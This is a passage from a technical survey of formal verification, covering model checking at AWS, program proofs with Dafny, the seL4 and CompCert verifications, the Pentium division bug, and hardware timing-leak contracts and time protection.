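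In another case, a bug had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modeling the algorithm, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. By then the team had already designed and reviewed a fix. When the engineer added the fix to the model, TLC showed that the problem could still occur in another way, so the team needed a stronger fix.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), an earlier version of the same paper, lists six specifications, ranging from 102 to 939 lines. Checking one of them, which described part of a lock manager, improved the team's confidence but missed a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

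These accounts come from the method's advocates, who had no similar teams working without it for comparison. The bugs are still good evidence, because a trace lists steps that anyone can follow. A check that finds no bugs is weaker evidence, because TLC checks a system of a fixed size. If it checks three servers and two clients, it will miss a bug that needs a fourth server. Newcombe and colleagues claim only "high confidence" from an instance they considered large enough.

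Some failures also violate none of the properties that the engineers checked. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and send their requests again. The extra load slows the server further, and more clients retry. Every request might still get an answer eventually, so no liveness property fails, but customers can't use the service. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes systems that stay in this condition until somebody reduces the load, and lists such failures among the main causes of cloud outages. Amazon studies them mostly by simulation, sometimes running its existing TLA+ models with probabilities added.

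Model checking has spread. Amazon Web Services (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories. According to the 2015 paper, engineers could get useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks, but Brooker and Desai report that many found it hard once it had spread beyond the first teams, which had perhaps been unusually keen. Since 2019 Amazon has developed P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. Engineers used P when they changed the storage service S3 so that a reader could no longer get an old version of a file just after someone had replaced it. They used model checking to remove several design bugs before the change went live.

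Model checking has also made systems faster, because engineers can try a risky shortcut on a model first. For example, modeling a protocol for the Aurora database in P and TLA+ revealed a way to commit a transaction across several machines in 1.5 network round trips instead of two, while keeping the same safety properties.

### The design and the code

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues reply that "we do not know". The repaired lock shows what can go wrong. Its proof depends on testing and setting the flag in one step. A programmer might implement this as:

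```
if flag == 0:
    flag = 1
```

This looks like the design, but the machine tests and sets the flag in separate steps, so the program has the same fault as the earlier lock. The model checker can't detect the mistake because it checks only the design. The same gap exists wherever a model treats a complicated operation as one step, and a specification of a few hundred lines has to make that simplification constantly.

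Newcombe and colleagues knew of no tool that could prove that code as large and complex as Amazon's matched its specification. They still thought it worthwhile to model the design, because mistakes in the code are very unlikely to correct a mistake in the design. A good model also gives programmers invariants to copy into the code as assertions, which are checks that report a violation while the program runs.

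Amazon has since narrowed the gap in several ways. In 2023 it built PObserve, which compares a running system's logs with the P specification and reports any violations. PObserve checks the real service, but only the runs that have happened. For Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, engineers proved security properties of one implementation, written in a language designed for verification. They then tested the production version, written in Rust, by comparing its answers with those of the proved one. For Firecracker, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart from the computers that host them, they used the tool Kani to prove key properties of the Rust code itself.

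## Proving programs correct, from a loop to an operating-system kernel

Program proof avoids the gap between a verified design and its code by taking the code itself as the system model. Loops make this difficult, because they can run any number of times. Hoare's example of 1969, division by repeated subtraction, shows how to handle them:

```
q = 0;  r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
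```

The program should leave the quotient in q and the remainder in r. As a Hoare triple, the specification is:

```
{a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0}  divide  {a = q·b + r  ∧  0 ≤ r < b}
```

### Working backwards through a loop

One way to prove a program correct is to start from the postcondition and work backwards, finding what must be true before each statement for the required condition to hold after it. Dijkstra called the least demanding such condition the weakest precondition. For an assignment, one finds it by replacing the variable in the required condition with the expression assigned to it. If x ≤ 10 must hold after `x = x + 1`, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it, so x can be at most 9. For an if-statement, one works backwards through each branch.

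This does not work directly for a loop, because nobody knows how many passes to go back through. Someone has to supply an invariant, which here is a = q·b + r with r at least 0. For a = 17 and b = 5, the values at each test of the loop condition are:

| q | r | q·b + r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 |

The loop stops at r = 2, because 2 is less than 5. The table covers one pair of inputs, but the proof has to cover all of them. At the start, q is 0 and r is a, so the invariant says that a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0, which the precondition guarantees. For a pass through the loop, we start from the invariant and work backwards:

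```
after the pass:       a = q·b + r               ∧  r ≥ 0
before q = q + 1:     a = (q + 1)·b + r         ∧  r ≥ 0
before r = r - b:     a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b)   ∧  r − b ≥ 0
simplified:           a = q·b + r               ∧  r ≥ b
```

The last line follows from the invariant and the loop condition, so every pass preserves the invariant. When the loop stops, its condition is false, so r < b. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.

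We still have to show that the loop stops. Each pass lowers r by b, which is at least 1, and r never goes below 0, so the number of passes is at most a. This is the only part of the proof that needs b > 0. If b were 0, the loop would run forever with the invariant true throughout, and the triple would still hold in Hoare's original sense, which covers only runs that finish.

### Turning annotations into solver queries

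Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, automates this calculation. The programmer writes the specification and the invariant into the code:

```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures  a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0;  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r && r >= 0
    decreases r
  {
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1;
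  }
}
```

Dafny turns each step of the proof into a formula and asks an SMT solver for values that would refute it. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, it asks for a solution to something like this:

```
a = q·b + r  ∧  r ≥ 0  ∧  r ≥ b  ∧  ¬( a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b)  ∧  r − b ≥ 0 )
```

There is no solution, so this step of the proof is complete. If the programmer leaves `r >= 0` out of the invariant, Dafny rejects the program, because the invariant now allows a negative remainder, such as q = 4 and r = −3, which satisfy 17 = 4·5 − 3. The program never reaches those values, but the invariant is the only information the verifier has about earlier passes. An error message may therefore result from a weak annotation in a correct program. The solver may also fail to reach an answer, especially on formulas that multiply variables, and programmers then add intermediate assertions until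 each step is easy enough to prove.

Verus does the same for programs in Rust. Dafny's `int` can be any size, but ordinary Rust integers have a fixed number of bits, so Verus also requires a proof that `q + 1` does not overflow. Rust's own rules mostly prevent one part of a program from changing data while another part is using it, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

Both tools verify one routine at a time. At each call, they check that the routine's precondition holds and then assume its postcondition, without examining its body. This keeps the queries small even in a large program, but people still have to write the annotations.

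### Finding invariants automatically

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, finds invariants without annotations by considering only simple kinds. An interval analysis, for example, tracks just the lowest and highest value that each variable could have. Suppose the array `t` has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    t[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
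```

At the first test of the loop condition, i lies in the interval [0, 0]. Allowing for one pass makes this [0, 1], and allowing for two makes it [0, 2]. Following a long loop pass by pass would take too long, so when the upper end keeps growing, the analysis tries [0, ∞). The loop condition cuts this to [0, 9] inside the loop, and adding 1 gives [1, 10], which is within [0, ∞). So [0, ∞) is an invariant, and every access to the array is safe.

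The same analysis gives a false alarm here, where x is between 0 and 10:

```
y = x
z = 100 / (x - y + 1)
```

The divisor is always 1, but the analysis tracks only that x and y both lie in [0, 10]. It therefore puts x − y in [−10, 10] and the divisor in [−9, 11]. Because that last interval contains 0, the analysis raises a false alarm for division by zero. The method is sound but incomplete because the intervals over-approximate the possible values. A finer analysis that also tracks differences between variables would avoid this alarm but use more time and memory.

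Static analysis can run on programs far too large for a full correctness proof. Facebook's tool Infer takes four hours to analyze the company's complete Android and iOS code and less than ten minutes to analyze a single change, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program*. The trade-off is that it checks only for null-pointer errors and leaked resources.

### Steps that a person has to find

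Some proofs need an idea that neither a solver nor an interval analysis is likely to find. Suppose a function reverses a list by reversing everything after the first element and then putting the first element at the end:

```
rev([]) = []
rev(x :: xs) = rev(xs) ++ [x]
```

Here `x :: xs` is the list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`, and `++` joins two lists. We can prove by induction that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. This means proving the claim for the empty list, then showing that it holds for `x :: xs` if it holds for `xs`. The second part requires `rev(rev(xs) ++ [x]) = x :: xs`. We may assume `rev(rev(xs)) = xs`, but we can't use this yet, because the outer `rev` is applied to `rev(xs) ++ [x]` rather than to `rev(xs)` alone.

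The proof needs a separate lemma, rev(ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev(ys), which has its own short proof by induction. The lemma turns the left side into x :: rev(rev(xs)), and the assumption reduces that to x :: xs, which completes the proof. In a proof assistant, a person states the lemma and chooses the induction, and the software does the routine rewriting and checks every step.

Large programs need thousands of such lemmas. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) developed a version of Hoare logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that let team members work largely independently on one proof. They used it in a 100,000-line proof about an executable model of seL4.

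### seL4: the theorem and its price

An operating-system kernel has full control of the machine, so a single fault in it can damage everything else. A microkernel limits this risk by keeping the privileged part small and moving drivers, networking and file systems into ordinary programs. seL4, a microkernel developed in Australia, does little more than run programs, manage memory, pass messages between programs, and control access through capabilities, which are tokens that give a program particular rights over a particular object.

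The main theorem is that every behavior of seL4's C code is one that its abstract specification allows, a property called refinement. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof's two stages. The first links the abstract specification to a detailed executable one, which the team generated from a prototype in the language Haskell. The second links the executable specification to the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified code cannot contain buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or crashes, because any of these would violate the theorem.

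The team finished this proof in July 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reported that the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C. Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. In the first stage, 80% of the effort went into invariants. seL4's parts depend heavily on each other, so an invariant about one part usually has to still hold after every operation in the others.

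Klein and colleagues put the combined cost of the code and proof at $362 per line. They compare this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Proof looks cheap only beside software that is already very expensive. By a standard estimate, developing seL4 with no special assurance would have taken 4 person-years.

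Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof reached it, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. For example, an Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many simple faults remained even in the relatively well-tested executable specification.

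### From correct to secure

A correct implementation of an insecure specification is still insecure. The team therefore proved that seL4 enforces integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission. This took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove the property for the abstract specification. Refinement preserves integrity, so the result also holds for the C code.

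Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn another's secrets without permission, took more than five times as long to prove. Refinement can destroy a secrecy guarantee if the specification leaves a choice open, as the machine that may print 0 or 1 showed. Removing such choices from seL4's specification and repairing the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months, and the confidentiality proof took about 20 more. The work also revealed several ways for information to leak that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. For most of these leaks, the theorem assumes that users have configured the system to prevent them.

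These proofs still assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. This work took about two person-years and found no genuine compiler faults in the version examined.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs assume is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version, some 1,200 lines that run when the machine starts, and the code that manages the processor's caches. Devices that write directly to memory could overwrite seL4, so the system must either have none or use verified drivers for them. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. The proofs also assume that the processor works, and *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) notes that they guarantee nothing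 if it doesn't.

Heiser also writes that the verification rules out crashes of seL4. Four months later, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a crash that affected verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. Every earlier version had this fault. The proofs missed it because they assumed that cache operations were correct. The release also fixed a flaw that let one program's value in a processor register overwrite another's, again in code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

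The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's verified code since 2009, although hundreds of tests run after every change and people have used seL4 in real systems for over a decade. Over the same period, developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The foundation benefits from a good record, but seL4's code and proofs are public, and an error in the verified code would be a striking result for anyone who found one.

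AI has recently made such searches much cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports an automated run that cost $1.2 million and confirmed 948 faults in Linux that could give a user extra privileges. Linux is unverified and about a thousand times larger than seL4, so their fault counts are not comparable. seL4 has had similar scrutiny. Version 17.0.0 fixes problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of them.

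### CompCert and the random programs

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, shows a similar pattern, and here the evidence comes from outsiders. Xavier Leroy wrote the compiler and used the proof assistant now called Rocq to prove that the assembly code it produces does only what the C program allows. According to Fisher and colleagues, the code and proof totaled 42,000 lines and took three person-years.

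They suggest two reasons why verifying CompCert took so much less work than verifying seL4. A compiler's specification is short once someone has defined the meaning of C and of assembly code, whereas a microkernel needs a long description of what each operation should do. A compiler is also a series of passes, so its proof splits into separate parts. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimization level.

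Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with random programs. Their tool, Csmith, generated a C program, compiled it with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. This method requires each program to have exactly one correct output, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation for which the C standard defines no meaning.

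Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out greater. Many of the bugs were in the middle part of the compilers, which rearranges programs to make them run faster.

In CompCert, they found no bugs in this middle part, which the proof covered. They found six wrong-code bugs in the front end, which reads the C program and was then unverified. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had room for a 16-bit number, but the model didn't include this limit, so CompCert could produce the number −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code,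 rejected it.

Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert may have done better than GCC partly because it optimizes less and so has less to get wrong. But Yang and colleagues also found 23 bugs in GCC and LLVM, another major compiler, that appeared even with optimization turned off. A more serious limitation is that Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so CompCert's clean result does not cover them.

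### Attacking a verified helicopter

A verified component can also protect a larger system that nobody has verified as a whole. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS. Researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

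A "red team" of professional security testers first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles, with full access to documents and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The researchers then rebuilt the software over three 18-month phases, and the red team assessed the new versions at the end of each phase. The rules excluded physical attacks, and everyone assumed the hardware was correct.

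For the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages designed to prevent memory errors. They also proved that the software would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and did not succeed.

The second phase was harder, because the vehicles also carried ordinary unverified software. seL4 isolated a Linux system, which ran a camera program, from the software that communicated with the ground. This time the red team started with full control of the Linux system. They could destroy the camera program but could not break out of the Linux system or disturb the flight. The article *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a later test, in February 2017, in which the helicopter flew its route safely with a pilot on board while malicious software from a camera and a USB stick attacked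 its mission computer.

Quanta Magazine (2016) called key parts of the helicopter's computer system "unhackable with existing technology". The trials cannot support that claim, because a failed attack, like a passed test, covers only what somebody tried. The trials also do not isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers added authentication and a new structure at the same time as the verified code. A fair comparison would have needed a third vehicle with the new structure and ordinary code.

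The second phase is still good evidence for isolation, because the attackers began inside the system and seL4's theorem predicted that they would stay in their compartment. But isolation can enforce only some requirements. On the quadcopter, it ensured that every command passed through one small component, which checked the sender's credentials. If that component had been faulty, or if someone had stolen valid credentials, seL4 would have worked correctly and still delivered false commands. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools did not prove that the system as a whole was secure.

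### Keeping a proof up to date

Code changes, and its proofs have to change with it. The seL4 team runs its proofs automatically after each change to find the parts that no longer work. Klein and colleagues give several examples of what repairs cost:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to write it | Effort to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New operation combining existing ones | A day | Less than a week |
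| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| New kind of capability for replies | Less than 5% of the code | About a year |

The size of a code change does not reliably predict how much proof work it will require. Reply capabilities needed little code, but they broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on, because seL4 now created and deleted capabilities in the middle of sending messages, which the earlier invariants did not allow for. The team never had to repair the proof after fixing a bug in verified C code, because it found no such bugs.

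Proof also slows down optimization. The team's fast route for common messages between programs originally took 224 processor cycles. The proof exposed a few faults in rare cases, and fixing them raised the time to 259 cycles. Further work brought it down to 227, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each further gain did less to justify the effort of proving it.

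Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If this held for a system with a specification a thousand times as large as seL4's, the proof would take a million times as much work. Dividing a system into independent parts would reduce the work, but existing systems are hard to divide this way. These estimates are based on proofs that people wrote mostly by hand, and AI has sharply reduced the work since 2025.

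seL4's proofs now exceed a million lines, but they cover different things on different processors. The position in autumn 2026, combining the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements by the verification company Proofcraft (2026), was:

| Processor family | Main properties proved |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Correct C code and machine code, integrity, confidentiality, correct setup of user programs |
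| 64-bit Arm | Correct C code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Correct C code (except the fast message route), integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 | Correct C code (except the fast message route) |

Each entry applies to particular settings, so a user who turns on an unverified feature may lose the guarantee. On 32-bit Arm, for instance, the security proofs cover a configuration without floating-point support.

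A version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars, limits how much processor time each task can use. In June 2026, Proofcraft completed the proof that this version's C code is correct on RISC-V, and it is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. All of these proofs apply to seL4 on a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a multicore design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

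## Hardware: verified circuits and the physics the model leaves out

All of these proofs assume that the processor computes correctly. In 1994 it became public that Intel's Pentium, released the year before, sometimes did not:

```
4,195,835 / 3,145,727  =  1.33382044…    correct
                          1.33373906…    on a faulty Pentium
```

Multiplying the wrong quotient by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. Most errors were much smaller, and only about one division in nine billion went wrong. As *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts, Intel had found the fault in its own tests and quietly corrected new chips before Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed it. Intel estimated that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that some customers might see one every few days. At first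 Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. In December it gave in and offered replacements to everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

The Pentium divided in base 4. At each step it looked up the next digit of the quotient, from −2 to 2, in a table indexed by the leading bits of the divisor d and the remainder p. Then it computed:

```
next p = 4 · (p − digit · d)
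```

The remaining digits can add or subtract at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, which is 2/3. So p − digit · d must lie between −2/3 · d and 2/3 · d, and the next p must lie within 8/3 · d of zero. This bound is an invariant, like the one for division by repeated subtraction. If p is 2.6 · d, the digit 2 leaves 0.6 · d, and the next p is 2.4 · d. But five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2. With the digit 0, the next p is 10.4 · d, which is too large for later digits to correct.

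Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* describes a microscope examination of the chip that found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake. To save time, the circuit added only the leading bits of the remainder, so a lookup could land one cell too low. The designers had to allow for this and apparently moved the wrong boundary line. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, said instead that engineers had relied on a faulty proof to shrink the table and that the testers had trusted them. But his account says the table came from the older 486 processor, which didn't have one.

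A machine-checked proof would have had to establish the invariant for every table entry, so it would have failed at the five bad ones. Within two years, researchers had published such proofs for dividers of this type. In 1995, Intel's rival AMD had the division routine of its K5 processor proved correct with the theorem prover ACL2. Intel expanded its own formal work, and a team spent about twenty person-years verifying the part of the 2008 Core i7 that executes instructions. For that part, formal verification replaced the usual testing against coverage targets. Both the Pentium affair and improvements in decision diagrams and solvers contributed to this change.

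### Comparing two versions of a circuit

Engineers usually describe a chip at register-transfer level, in code that states what value each register takes at the next tick of the clock. Software translates this code into logic gates and then rearranges the gates to save time, space or power. Equivalence checking proves that each version computes the same function as the one before it.

Take a circuit that outputs a if s is 1 and b if s is 0, and a rewritten version of it:

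```
original:    out = (s ∧ a) ∨ (¬s ∧ b)
rewritten:   out = (s ∨ a) ∧ (¬s ∨ b)
```

The checker gives both circuits the same inputs and asks a SAT solver for values that make the outputs differ. The solver returns s = 1, a = 1, b = 0. The original then outputs 1, but the rewritten circuit outputs 0 because its second bracket is false. The negation is in the wrong bracket, so an engineer moves it:

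```
corrected:   out = (¬s ∨ a) ∧ (s ∨ b)
```

Both circuits reduce to a when the solver tries s = 1 and to b when it tries s = 0. No input makes them differ, so they are equivalent.

For circuits with millions of gates, the tools pair the registers in the two versions and compare only the logic between registers. This keeps most queries small, though multipliers with different internal structures remain hard to compare.

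Equivalence checking does not catch mistakes that are already in the reference design. If the Pentium's register-transfer code had the wrong table, gates that matched it would have had the wrong table too. In its repair, Intel filled every unused table entry with 2, which made the circuit about a third smaller. An equivalence checker would report that the old and new tables differ unless an engineer specified which entries the divider never reads, and the original designers had been wrong about which entries those were.

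### Checking the design itself

To find mistakes in the register-transfer code, engineers write assertions such as this one, in the language SystemVerilog:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) request |-> ##[1:3] grant);
```

The assertion requires that whenever `request` is 1 at a clock tick, `grant` is 1 between one and three ticks later. A model checker can try to prove this for all runs, given assumptions about the circuit's inputs. A simulator can check the same assertion, but only on the runs it performs. Decision diagrams and solvers often struggle with arithmetic units, so people use theorem provers to establish invariants like the one for the Pentium's divider, and check the divider's lookup table automatically.

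A whole processor needs a larger specification, the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. Reineke (2026) notes in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that Arm has released an executable formal model of one of its instruction sets. Researchers have written models of Arm and RISC-V, an open instruction set, in a language called Sail. Intel and AMD still define their x86 instructions in prose and pseudocode, and neither has adopted any of the formal models academics have written.

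An instruction-set model executes one instruction at a time, whereas a processor works on several at once. The proof therefore compares the two each time an instruction retires, meaning that its results become final. The processor's registers and memory must then match the model's next state, and they must not change between retirements. This is a form of refinement in which many clock ticks leave the abstract state unchanged. Arm has used model checkers to compare its commercial processors with its instruction-set model. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) addresses the harder case of several processors that execute instructions out of order.

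### Why hardware came first, and how many chips still fail

Hardware suits these methods better than most software does. A circuit has a fixed number of registers, so its state is finite, and it has no recursion or growing data structures. It often repeats the same small block many times, and a common clock divides its behavior into steps. Mistakes also cost more to fix. A new version of a chip, called a respin, costs millions of dollars and takes months, while a software company can release a fix overnight. Intel could not patch the Pentium's microcode, the low-level instructions stored inside the chip, because it was permanently set during manufacture.

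SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that engineers used formal property checking in 35% of chip designs and ready-made automatic checks in 32%. These figures exclude equivalence checking, which is routine. Property checking is more common in larger designs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification In Crisis* reports its use in about half of projects with more than ten million gates.

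Even so, in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* lists 320 such respondents. Comparing these results with the 32% reported in 2020 is less reliable because the organizers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, according to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*.

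*Verification In Crisis*, sponsored by a formal-verification company, argues that timely use of formal methods could have prevented all the respins caused by logical faults. The survey can't support this, and the article acknowledges that nobody has measured how adoption affects the number of bugs. The fall in success doesn't show that formal methods don't work either, since the chips have changed too. Logical faults remain a major cause of respins, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, clocking and security. Many of these problems arise between parts that different teams have checked separately.

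### Correct results that leak secrets

Even a processor that correctly implements its instruction set can reveal secrets through timing. Reading main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, so processors keep recently used data in caches, where a read takes only a few. A program that times its own reads can therefore learn something about which data another program has used.

Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks published in 2018, combined this with speculative execution. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will pass and carry on before the result is ready. If the prediction is wrong, the processor may already have read a secret from outside the array and used it to choose the address of another read. The processor discards both results, but the second read has changed the cache, and an attacker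 can use timing to find out which address it used. In Meltdown, the forbidden read crossed a permission boundary, and the processor acted on the data before enforcing the permission.

In both cases the final contents of registers and memory were what the instruction set required, so a proof of compliance would not have revealed the leak. Ruling out the leak requires proving noninterference in a model that includes time.

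### Faults in the physical device

Other failures break the assumption that the device behaves like a logical circuit. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. A program proof normally assumes that memory returns whatever the program last wrote, so one flipped bit can make the proof's conclusion false even if the proof contains no error.

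Some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. The chip's layout left too little electrical margin, a flaw that checking the logic would not find. Intel sold the bad chips with a label restricting them to 16-bit software. Manufacturing can also produce a few bad copies of a good design, some of which pass the factory's tests. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they were finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that silently computed wrong results.

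Someone could also tamper with the layout after the last equivalence check, or with the finished chip. The proof would still be correct, but it would describe a different circuit from the one in the device. This matters most when the person holding the chip wants it to fail, which might be true of chips meant to enforce rules on AI. Error-correcting memory, factory tests and physical inspection reduce these risks, but they provide evidence about particular devices rather than proofs about a design.

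### Leakage contracts

For timing, researchers have extended the specification. A leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of a memory access. It is sound for a processor if an attacker can never learn more than the contract lists:

```
for all runs r and s that start with the same caches and predictors:
    contract_trace(r) = contract_trace(s)  →  attacker_view(r) = attacker_view(s)
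```

Reineke describes a simple processor whose division unit takes 32 cycles, or only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which division reveals only the dividend is unsound, because 0/0 and 0/42 have the same dividend but take different times. A contract that reveals the whole divisor is sound but too restrictive, since it would stop programmers from dividing by any secret number. The best contract reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

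If a program's contract trace does not depend on its secrets, and the processor satisfies the contract, then what an attacker can observe does not depend on them either. Cryptographers had long worked this way informally, avoiding branching on secrets, using them as memory addresses, or passing them to instructions with variable timing. Spectre showed that processors did not satisfy the contract this practice assumed.

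*Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proofs that processor designs at register-transfer level satisfy leakage contracts. The proofs cover three open-source RISC-V processors, DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, and assume an attacker who sees when each instruction retires. They do not show that the processors compute correctly, which requires other methods. Writing a good contract is also difficult, so *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that proposes a contract, searches for leaks the contract misses, and revises it until a proof succeeds. The tool produced proven contracts for six RISC-V processors, in less than 48 hours each.

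*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) uses the proof assistant Rocq to prove together that a processor computes correct results and that it has no timing leaks beyond those listed in its contract. The processor has a four-stage pipeline, predicts branch outcomes, and implements part of the RISC-V instruction set. The proof failed at first because the contract omitted a leak. A program can set the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, and that address affects which instructions run next. Earlier work on constant-time software had also missed this leak.

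Lau and colleagues then combined the processor proof with an analysis of a compiled encryption program, Salsa20. They proved that the timing of every clock cycle is independent of the key and the message. The proof still relies on a trusted model of memory and an unverified 200-line translation into SystemVerilog, and it does not cover power consumption or physical access. Other researchers have written contracts for power consumption and verified Ibex against one of them.

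Nobody outside the manufacturers can do this for the processors in ordinary laptops and data centers, because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks the designs are probably too complex for even the manufacturers to do it with current methods. Researchers instead run pairs of programs that should look the same under a contract and measure whether they do. These tests have revealed previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, but these guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation.

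### Time protection

A leakage contract helps a carefully written program protect its secrets, but it does not stop a malicious program from deliberately leaking data, for example by filling chosen parts of a cache so that another program can time them. Time protection makes the operating system responsible for preventing this. The system gives each security domain its own part of the large caches and clears the smaller ones whenever it switches between domains. Because clearing takes longer after some programs than others, the system also pads every switch to a fixed length.

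This is impossible to do completely on current x86 and Arm processors because they hold some state that no available instruction can clear, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) therefore added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor. In experiments, it closed every known channel of this kind on that processor and enlarged the circuit by only 0.4%. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to OpenC910, a faster processor that executes instructions out of order, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

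Proving the absence of timing leaks has been harder for seL4, whose existing confidentiality theorem excludes timing. Nobody can predict the exact sequence of memory accesses on a modern processor, so Buckley and colleagues instead use the set of all addresses a domain might access. They proved that if this set stays within the domain's own memory, and the hardware meets its contract, then no information leaks through timing. The result assumes a single core and domains that do not communicate with each other.

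The work of connecting this theorem to seL4 itself is unfinished. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that tracking the addresses directly broke existing proofs in more than 685 places, even after some repairs. The team now uses the invariant that references between objects never lead outside a fixed set of addresses. As of September 2026, the proof for seL4's abstract specification was in progress and the one for its C code was still to come. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the German company PlanV will verify the hardware that implements fence.t.

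## Proofs and measurements of probability

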